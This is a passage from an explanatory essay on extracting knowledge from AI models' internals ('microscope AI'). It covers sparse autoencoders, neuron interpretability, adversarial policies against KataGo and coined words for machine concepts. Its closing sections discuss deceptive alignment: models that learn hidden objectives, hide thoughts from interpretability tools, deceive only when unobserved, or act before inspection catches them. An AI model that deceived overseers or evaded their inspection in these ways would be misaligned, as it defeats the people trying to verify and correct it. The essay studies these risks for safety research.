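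Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, explain why this can happen. They treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations and work out when the activations are enough to identify them, which they often are not. For example, a unit that is active for half of all inputs might detect a concept present in half of them, or a concept that is present in three quarters of them and activates the unit in two thirds of those (¾ × ⅔ = ½). Someone who sees only the unit cannot tell which.

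The same ambiguity affects dictionaries. In the earlier toy example, an SAE could build the same activations exactly from the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) or from (0.6, 0.8) alone. It is designed to use fewer features, so it would favor the shorter description whether or not the network uses it.

Squires and Ravikumar use their framework to derive a classic result about when the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features. It requires two conditions:

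- No input activates more than s features.
- In any set of 2s directions from the dictionary, no direction is a combination of the others.

The second condition ensures that two different codes with at most s active features each can't produce the same activations. If they did, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that sums to zero, which the condition forbids. The toy dictionary meets the condition if only one feature can be active at a time, because no two of its directions are parallel. It fails the condition if two can be active, because the third direction is a combination of the first two.

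Most SAEs lack this guarantee. Many only discourage long codes rather than forbidding them, and ordinary training does not enforce the condition on directions. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and activations that are sums of a few features, which may not be true of a real network.

#### Common features, rare features and shared planes

Features that reappear are more trustworthy than those that don't. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the reappearing features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

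But a feature that doesn't reappear in another SAE may still reflect something real. Two SAEs can learn the same plane in activation space but describe it with different directions. One might use (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). No feature in one SAE closely matches a feature in the other, so researchers who compare only single features would wrongly discard the plane.

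Rare concepts are a bigger worry for microscope AI, because a concept that people have missed may well be one that seldom comes up. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. They tested whether four types of SAE could recover the features. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were common ones.

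The team also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on how easy their features were to describe (0.87 against 0.90), and as well on a test in which researchers edit the model's answers by changing features (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The results don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because in one version each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

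### What the studies checked

Researchers therefore have four main checks on an explanation: comparing the model with random networks, predicting new data, intervening on the activations, and repeating the work with other training runs or methods. Predicting new data can test claims about the model or about the world. If an explanation predicts how the model responds to new inputs, that is evidence that it describes the model faithfully. A marker that predicts the diagnosis of new patients is supported whether or not the model used it.

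| Study | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead in Leela (Jenner and colleagues) | Probe beat one on an untrained network; interventions changed the chosen move | Each puzzle has one winning first move |
| New concepts in AlphaZero (Schut and colleagues) | Vectors fitted further positions; a student network improved on positions it had not seen | Grandmasters solved more puzzles, scored against AlphaZero's own moves |
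| Protein features (Simon and Zou) | No database matches with shuffled weights; matches held on a second set of proteins; intervention worked for collagen | Some suggested labels agreed with another database |
| DNA fragment length (Goodfire) | Attribution pointed to features that track length | Length predicted Alzheimer's in 25 new people, with wide uncertainty |
| Blood vessels in the retina (Delavari and colleagues) | Attribution maps and altered photographs suggested the markers | Five of nine markers held in 400 new photographs |

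Jenner and colleagues have the strongest evidence of faithfulness, because a probe and several interventions support the same account. The medical studies have better evidence that their findings are true than that the knowledge is in their models. For the blood study, it would be informative to compare Pleiades with a randomly initialized copy, because even an untrained network would probably represent fragment length.

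Agreement across training runs is the weakest point in all this work. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from one trained AlphaZero network, although McGrath and colleagues had shown that AlphaZero's opening preferences can change between runs. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer of their protein model, but used them to choose the SAE with the best database matches, not to check which features recurred. Methods also disagreed about the retina, where attribution maps pointed to the optic disc but Korot and colleagues' tests on diseased eyes pointed to the fovea.

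Random networks may produce fewer false findings in chess than in language. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that in language, a rare word already stands for a fairly specific idea, so even a random network passes on a meaningful pattern. A useful chess idea, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare or appear as directly in the input.

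Interventions can also mislead, because networks often have more than one way to produce the same output. Suppose pathways A and B are each enough to make a network choose a certain move. An explanation that includes either pathway alone reproduces the choice. If a researcher deletes A, B may take over, and A will appear to have no role. Méloux and colleagues conclude that an intervention can measure a component's effect accurately without showing that the mechanism lies in that component.

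### Can people read individual neurons after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. If people could interpret neurons directly, they would not have to choose between SAE dictionaries, because a trained network has only one set of neurons. Two teams could still interpret a neuron differently, but they would be studying the same unit.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had earlier helped persuade the field of the opposite. One of the best-known examples for that earlier view was a neuron in an early image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting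 a V shape common to both.

Cammarata also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, treating the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. About 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some strange combinations made sense once Cammarata saw how they had developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

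In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study of a single model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also gave a language model a short description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but it only had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, so a description as vague as "American places" might do well for a neuron that detects Colorado. In a harder test, the language model predicted a neuron's strong activations word by word. Using these predictions in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

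Anthropic's study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines how neurons affect the model's output. One neuron promotes the name "John" both in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts have little in common, and an automatic description of them did not mention John, but the neuron's effect on the output is easy to understand. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because the same neuron could still play different roles in different texts. Shone and Dunlap also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

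Some independent evidence supports using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computations involve about as few neurons as SAE features. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons gave worse explanations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, than directions found by principal component analysis. Newer networks may differ, since Cammarata credits changes in network design with making neurons easier to read.

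#### What the critics dispute

The news report on the essay relays three replies that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

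These replies don't necessarily contradict Cammarata's figures, because people could understand nearly every neuron individually and still have little idea how the neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, measures the size of this problem by counting the neurons that 23 models need for each word or word fragment, allowing each model the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

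If Cammarata is right, researchers trying to extract knowledge could start from a network's own neurons and avoid the arbitrary choices of an SAE. If Shone and Dunlap are right, researchers should interpret a unit by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it, whereas biologists have mostly looked at the proteins that activate a feature. The inneratom-ai result suggests that reading off a whole computation gets harder as models grow, although a single useful fact might depend on far fewer neurons. Hilton's objection matters more to anyone who wants a complete account of a model than to someone looking for one new marker or motif.

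These results don't show whether biologists can interpret the neurons of a protein model. Simon and Zou found far fewer matches to known biology among neurons than among SAE features. But their "neurons" were the 320 numbers that each layer passes to the next, whereas Tigges and colleagues studied the units inside the MLP blocks. Comparing a protein model's MLP units with Swiss-Prot would be an easy way to test whether the results from language models also hold for protein models.

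The descriptions of neurons also use concepts that people already have. If a model knows something new, the neurons that represent it may be among the few percent that nobody can explain, mixed in with neurons that are just messy.

### Faithful explanations of mistaken models

Even a perfect extraction tool would reproduce a model's mistakes. One common mistake is relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Shortcuts often come from a confounder, something that affects both the input and the answer. Zech and colleagues (2018) studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, and networks could tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly. A network could therefore do well partly by recognizing the hospital. A network trained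 on X-rays from both hospitals did noticeably worse on X-rays from a third hospital.

Inspection can expose a shortcut when people know the subject well. If a model recognizes a fish by the angler's fingers, anyone can see that the fingers are not part of the fish. This check doesn't work for machine-unique knowledge, because people can't tell a new shortcut from a new discovery when both are unfamiliar. In the blood study, for instance, inspecting Pleiades' internals cannot show whether short fragments reflect Alzheimer's or the way the samples were handled.

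#### The ring that Go programs misjudge

A model with superhuman ability can still make basic errors. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

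In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until it is too late to save the ring. One member of the team, a strong amateur, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

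KataGo plays as if something false about rings of stones were true. Suppose researchers extracted the rule it uses to judge whether a group of stones is safe. Their explanation could pass every test of faithfulness, and the rule would give the right answer in almost all ordinary games, because rings seldom occur. A Go grandmaster who learned the rule would probably play better, but would also misjudge rings.

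KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with these rings to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them, and the other used a different type of network. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

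People have also used the trick against other strong Go programs. Programs trained separately by different teams can therefore share the same mistake, and agreement between models doesn't prove that what they have learned is true. If AlphaZero has a similar blind spot, grandmasters in the chess study would have scored higher for copying it.

### Testing what comes out

Extraction produces hypotheses. A model's accuracy can make a hypothesis worth testing, but the test has to come from outside the model and should include cases chosen to break the hypothesis. The KataGo attacker did this in Go, as did the mathematicians who designed knots to break their first conjecture. Both found errors that ordinary data had missed.

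Chess players can test an extracted idea against strong opponents, including a program trained to exploit it. Biologists can change the amino acids that activate a feature and measure what happens to the protein. Mathematicians can confirm an extracted claim only by proving it. Physicists can check a formula's predictions in conditions outside the training data. This check is important because one model predicted orbits almost perfectly without having learned the law of gravitation.

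To test a diagnostic marker, medical researchers only need patients from other hospitals and samples from sick and healthy people that laboratories have handled in the same way. A decision about treatment requires more evidence. The asthma rule would have kept passing tests on new patients from hospitals with the same policy, because those patients would also have gone to intensive care. To discover the mistake, researchers would have had to know how the hospitals treated these patients, or compare them with similar patients who received ordinary care.

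## Can people understand concepts they have no words for?

A true claim extracted from a model doesn't help people if nobody can understand it. Olah expected this problem to appear once models outperformed people. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes Olah's curve of how easy models are to interpret at different levels of ability. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret. Larger ones are confusing, in Olah's view, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Beyond human ability, he conjectured, models would use "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

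Hubinger presents the curve as a conjecture, without measurements. The curve fits the late decline in AlphaZero's probes for threats, but that decline doesn't show that a clear but alien concept replaced the familiar one.

### Testing the curve with pictures

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand the features of six image models. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labeled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learned from images alone or from images paired with text.

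The team trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps showing where it activated, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence. The team analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

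A click on a spot with above-average activation earned this score:

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p is the share of the photograph with weaker activation than the clicked spot, and p₀ is the share with weaker activation than the photograph's average. If p₀ is 0.6 and someone clicks on a spot with stronger activation than 90% of the photograph, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A spot with average activation scores 0.5, whether the feature is concentrated or spread out.

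Earlier studies had asked people, who could often guess by elimination, which of two images activated a unit. When Colin and colleagues replaced the helpful examples with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. An earlier study had ranked the first model slightly higher, at 83% against 80%, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order.

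| Model | Training | Click score (out of 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood ViT-B better than any of the four foundation models, which are about the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that the foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That would match the end of Olah's curve, except that the features were not crisp and tended to spread over large parts of an image. People did better on models with more concentrated features. DINOv3, whose training encourages concentrated features, scored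 much higher on clicks than DINOv2.

The team found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three benchmarks, and concludes that interpretability is unrelated to capability. Six models are too few to establish this, because a correlation across so few has to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be significant. All six correlations with image classification and segmentation were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, so more capable models could well be harder to understand.

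DINOv2 scored lowest on both clicks and agreement, yet people were most confident about its features, so a researcher's feeling of having understood a feature is poor evidence that they have. Olah expects alien concepts to take more and more effort to learn, but the participants were members of the public who spent 10 to 13 minutes on the task. The study therefore can't show what an expert would learn in a month.

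Some of what looks alien in a model may not be worth learning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), language models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary.

### Coining words for a model's concepts

Even a useful concept is hard to discuss without a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for concepts that only machines have. Familiar words can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give its concept a new name, to remind researchers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

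One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe a new concept. The three researchers accept that this may always be possible, but say the descriptions could be too long to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. The researchers reply that the concepts may have grown closer while models were catching up with people, but will probably grow further apart as models become superhuman.

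They also acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't explain it. A new word helps only if the learner can understand the concept, as they think the grandmasters could with AlphaZero's ideas. Biologists already have index numbers that serve as names for unfamiliar protein features, but still don't know what the features mean.

#### Training a new word

A language model represents each word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word for a concept, researchers create a new embedding. They put the word into prompts, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each prompt with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training on these examples adjusts only the new embedding.

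Let c be how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen since training began, and r the same for the rejected response. A typical loss is

loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. The first term favors widening the gap between the two responses. The second favors making the preferred response more likely, so that training can't succeed just by making the rejected one less likely. At the start, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If β is 0.2, c rises to 5 and r falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44.

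In an early experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word to mean a response that the language model Gemma scores highly. They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each prompt, then trained the word with the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good responses, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When they asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused. This suggests that Gemma gives refusals low scores, but the researchers could already see that in the scores themselves.

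Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts. They also asked the model a list of questions about what each word meant, and a second model condensed the answers into one long description. They then tested whether that description could replace the word in a prompt. Each method's score is the share of the gap between the model's normal responses and the training examples that it closed.

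| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For short answers, the model normally wrote 787 words and the training examples averaged 90. A score of 105% means the new word brought answers down to about 55 words.

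The long descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that the model had never seen the words defined. But a description can work on a model without meaning anything to a person. When the team asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, the model produced "lack". The team then asked it for "a lack answer", and the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

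They also trained three words together: one for short answers, one for answers containing more numbers, and one for answers that are more probable according to Gemini. The third word comes closest to naming a machine concept, since a person can't easily tell which of two answers is more probable by that measure. The model gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, but only 28% of the time when given five examples instead.

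A separate test in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) was less encouraging. For short answers, a new word closed 95.5% of the gap, barely more than the 94.8% closed by an ordinary written instruction. For answers suited to children, the new word closed only 69.2%, while the instruction closed 85.7%. Using both new words in one prompt lowered the score for child-friendliness to 23.4%, although being able to combine words easily is supposed to be one of the method's advantages. The model also described the child-friendly style with invented words such as "Poornessily", which the researchers suspect were failed attempts at the new word.

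All these experiments measured whether a model responded to a word, not whether a person who used the word came to understand the concept. Most of the concepts already had ordinary names, so the experiments show that the training works but not that it can convey something new.

### Letting the model teach

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model itself should help people understand it. In agentic interpretability, a language model talks with a person, works out what they know or find confusing, and adapts its explanations. It also takes the initiative, for example by suggesting a topic the person hasn't asked about.

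Their main example is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, then introduce a concept called "super_chess_37" through puzzles chosen for that player. Unlike the grandmasters in the real study, the player could ask questions. The idea draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone.

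To find out whether the lesson worked, researchers would show the person new examples and ask whether the concept applies. The correct answer is f(x, y), where x is an input, y is the model's output and f is the function that defines the concept. The score is how often the person's answers are correct. For a concept vector v from AlphaZero, f could record whether v · z is above some threshold, where z is the network's activations for a position. A player who had learned the concept should be able to tell positions that contain it from equally difficult ones that don't. This would test the concept more directly than checking whether players find AlphaZero's moves. If researchers can't calculate f, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the person gets better at a task, such as winning chess games.

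Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behavior, particularly if the model is deceptive, so they recommend direct inspection for high-stakes safety work. Even a cooperative model often can't explain its own behavior, much as native speakers can use grammatical rules that they can't explain. The learner's replies also shape the lesson, so each person receives a different one and results will be hard to reproduce. They suggest using language models in place of human students during development, but the final test would still have to involve real people.

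The proposal also differs from microscope AI because the person learns from what the model says, not from inspecting its internals. Researchers could still use inspection to find the concept and the answers to the test. Kim and colleagues imagine researchers altering a model's internals while questioning it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery.

### Correct moves that nobody can explain

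New words and patient teaching help only if there is something compact to teach, and solved chess endgames show that sometimes there isn't. A tablebase is a database that gives the result of every position with a given small number of pieces, assuming perfect play. Programs build it backwards from checkmate, first finding the positions where White can mate in one move, then those where White can force mate in two, and so on.

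The longest forced mate found with seven pieces takes 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). White starts with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. After six moves, White promotes the pawn to a knight instead of a second queen. Both kings then move all over the board, and Black's pieces look, if anything, freer after 400 moves than after 200. Every move is correct, but the only known reason for most of them is that they lead to mate in the fewest moves.

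Nothing in a tablebase is hidden, so better tools for looking inside would not help. Tablebases are also so large that a partial one for eight pieces, described in Lichess' *Op1*, takes up 63 tebibytes, or about 69 trillion bytes. The rules of chess and the method of working backwards fit on a few pages, so in one sense the 549-move win has a short explanation. But no player can carry out that calculation in her head, and nobody has found a shorter set of principles to replace it.

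This is an extreme case, because researchers picked it for its length. People have understood other long endings. Winning with two knights against a pawn can take 115 moves, and ChessBase notes that tablebases confirmed much of what the theorists Troitsky and Chéron had worked out about it. Unlike a tablebase, a neural network has far too few parameters to store every position separately. To play well, it has to find patterns that cover many positions, though there may be too many patterns for anyone to learn.

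Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, argues that neural networks in general are much bigger than any human account of them, and that they use at least some of that extra size. People can work out how InceptionV1 detects curves, and might build up from there to how it tells dogs from cats, but its parts are also linked by many weak connections that matter to its success. Steiner predicts that researchers will understand the large, obvious parts of networks and miss a great deal of computation in the small ones.

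*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* attributes the difficulty of understanding language models to the subject matter they have to represent rather than to neural networks. Any system that predicts everything people write has to represent an enormous range of things, so it would be hard to understand whatever its design.

#### When part of the picture is enough

Olah was more optimistic about understanding whole networks. According to Hubinger, Olah thought people could eventually translate a network into readable code, though the result might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Thousands of programmers maintain Linux without any one of them knowing all of it.

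In a comment on Steiner's essay, a reader called beren says that perhaps 20% of a network's circuits account for 80% of what it does. Steiner answers that the last 0.01 bits of a language model's loss can make a big difference to its abilities. If that figure applies to each word, the difference over a 1,000-word text is 10 bits, so the better model gives the text a probability about 1,000 times as high as the worse model does.

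Steiner's argument, like Hilton's, matters less to a scientist looking for one new marker or motif than to someone who needs to rule out dangerous behavior, because the danger could lie in the part of the model that nobody has understood. *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* argues that even partial understanding could help settle disputes about how models will behave in new situations.

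People also use knowledge they only partly understand. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for about 70 years without fully knowing how it works. They trust it because of a long history of experiments and clinical trials. People could come to trust a finding extracted from an AI model in the same way, as long as they understood it well enough to design the trial. Carter worries that AI systems will produce so many discoveries, in such unfamiliar terms, that no human institution can evaluate them.

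People could also discard whatever they can't understand and act only on the rest. This probably works better for facts about the world than for strategies. The best way to play chess is complicated even though the rules are simple, and a player who used only the moves she understood would fail to win the 549-move endgame.

#### Leaving the detail to AI assistants

Hubinger suspects that Olah's curve turns down at the end only because it assumes that people interpret models unaided. People working with AI assistants might find that models stay interpretable, or become more so, as they improve.

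Researchers have begun to build such assistants. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent extracts features from a language model and another explains them. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) presents predictive models designed for AI agents to read. Its tests use language models as the readers, and it acknowledges that the scores may not show how well people would understand the predictive models.

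If only the assistant understands the finding, the person has to take its word for it. Carter wants AI systems built to explain discoveries rather than make them. Their explanations would still have to leave something out, and the person would need a way to tell whether the missing part mattered.

#### Checking what nobody has read

A formal check avoids this problem by proving that the whole network, including the parts nobody can interpret, has some property. People only need to understand the property and the program that verifies the proof.

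A tablebase shows how this could work. Let d be the number of moves White needs to force mate, with d = 0 at checkmate. If the table is right, every other winning position satisfies one of these rules:

White to move: d = 1 + the smallest d that White can reach

Black to move: d = the largest d that Black can reach

A short program can check both rules for every winning position in the table. If they hold, each white move in the 549-move win brings mate closer whatever Black does. A person can be certain of this without understanding any of the moves, but still won't know how to win a similar ending without the table.

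Nobody knows whether such proofs are feasible for large neural networks. They also require an exact definition of the property. Checkmate has one, but nobody can define "this patient has Alzheimer's" as a condition on the numbers that enter a network.

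## Does reading the internals avoid deceptive answers?

People who can neither understand a finding nor prove it have to trust the model that produced it, which is hardest when the model might gain something by misleading them. Microscope AI began as a safety proposal partly because inspecting a model's internals seemed to avoid this problem.

For example, when a poker program bluffs, it bets as if its hand were strong. But to calculate whether the bluff is worth the risk, it has to keep track of how weak the hand is. The bet would not fool anyone who could read the hand from the program's activations.

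The general argument has four steps:

1. A deceptive answer is one that a model chooses for its effect on the listener.
2. A model that has learned only to predict data does not choose its activations for their effect on someone who reads them.
3. Even a model that does deceive people needs accurate beliefs about the world to succeed.
4. Reading those beliefs from the activations therefore gets around the lie.

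"Beliefs" here means information that a model represents and uses. Much of the argument comes from a forum discussion under Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. One commenter wrote that the important safety feature of a microscope is that the model does not represent the consequences of its outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. A robot vacuum cleaner can't work this way, because it has to predict what its motors will do to the floor. Another commenter pointed out that a microscope can be useful even if the model's goals are bad, since an accurate picture of the world helps with almost any goal.

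Some false answers involve no deception. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives the example of a language model that can write a piece of code correctly but repeats a bug it has often seen people make. Inspection might recover the correct version, and nothing in the model would interfere with the inspection. Deceptive alignment is more serious. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, uses the term for an AI that has goals its designers did not intend and strategically deceives people to achieve them. Such a model behaves badly only when it thinks nobody is watching.

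### What training rewards

Training doesn't push a protein model towards misleading activations, because the model doesn't score better when a biologist misreads them. The same is true of a poker program whose opponents saw its bets but never its activations.

One commenter on the forum objected that a microscope also has to be trained to score well, for example at predicting the next word. It is a microscope only because of how people use it after training, so developers still need a training method that is safe for a very capable model. The commenter who had made the original point agreed that nobody knew whether such a method existed. He had half-jokingly suggested training the model on a computer in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and then digging the computer up to inspect the model. He warned that even then, an ambitious system might have left booby traps on its hard drive.

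The argument also depends on where the data come from. Suppose researchers read in a model's activations that a bank is weak, and customers withdraw their money. The bank fails, and the failure enters the next round of training data. The belief may have been false at first, but it now looks correct, and training will reinforce it. This can happen with banks, prices and elections because they respond to what people believe, unlike protein sequences.

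Developers can undermine the argument by training a model to satisfy an interpretability tool, because the model can learn to pass the tool's checks while keeping what the tool was meant to find. According to *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, hiding its thoughts might be extremely hard for a model without that kind of training pressure, and careful observers would probably see it learning to do so.

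### When a predictor starts to search

A model might also learn to pursue an objective of its own, even if its developers only wanted predictions. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to get through mazes. It might learn rules of thumb about when to turn left or right, or it might look at the whole maze, search through the possible paths and take the best one. Training can produce either, because both do well.

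A network that searches may be searching for something other than what its developers intended. If every training maze had a green door at the exit, the network might search for green doors, and its developers would see only that it kept reaching the exit.

Hubinger hopes that a simple prediction task won't produce a network with objectives like this. In his version of microscope AI, researchers stop if they find any optimization. But he acknowledges that even a pure predictor may have to search.

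A network can search as part of making a prediction without deceiving anyone, just as a crime novelist can work out how a thief would rob a bank without planning to rob one. The danger begins when the network searches over its own outputs for ones that will have some effect on the people who see them.

A ban on all optimization would also reject models that are worth reading. Leela's network, for example, appears to look ahead at future moves and might well fail the check. For some other proposals in his 2020 overview, Hubinger suggests checking for a narrower property he calls myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely the output matches the real data, and ignores the output's effects. Myopia would rule out deception and might be easier to verify than the absence of deceptive thoughts. A chess network could look ahead on the board and still be myopic.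 Hubinger presents the myopia check as a possibility rather than a working test.

The experiments on Leela show that researchers can detect some kinds of search. But Jenner and colleagues knew the rules of chess, used puzzles with a single winning first move, and knew which square each later move would land on. Someone checking a language model for an unknown objective would have none of these advantages.

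Another problem, Hubinger warns, is that a model might start to optimize, and perhaps become deceptive, before the available tools can detect it. Once it is deceptive, it may try to hide the evidence. In discussing a different proposal, he therefore argues that inspections during training need to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. Even an inspector more capable than the model might miss deception, because hiding it could be easier than finding it.

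### Would a perfect predictor be safe?

Hubinger's most unusual objection applies to a predictor with no limits on its computing power. It comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argued that the "universal prior" is malign. The universal prior is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. It keeps the programs that reproduce the data so far and gives each one a weight that depends on its length:

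weight = 2^(−length in bits)

The prediction is a weighted vote of these programs. A program that is 20 bits shorter than another gets about a million times as much weight.

One program that fits the data might describe our universe and the place in it where the data come from. Another might describe a simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that someone is using the universal prior to make decisions, and try to influence the result. They would predict our data correctly for a long time, then give a false prediction when it mattered. If their program were shorter than the first program, the universal prior would give it most of the weight.

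Hubinger concludes that perfect prediction might therefore involve deceptive optimization. Such a predictor would contain beings who chose its predictions for their effect on us. Reading its internals might still reveal the deception, but we could no longer assume that nobody inside was trying to mislead us.

He also replies that no computer can run the universal prior, that practical approximations to it could be completely safe, and that a reliable check for optimization would prevent the problem.

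The reply is convincing for today's scientific models. ESM-2 does a fixed and fairly small amount of computation for each protein, far too little to simulate a civilization. Still, the argument shows that accurate predictions alone can't prove a model safe, because a deceptive predictor would also be accurate until it had a reason not to be. This applies to any model that can pursue an objective, including models far too small to simulate a universe.

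### The diamond and the camera

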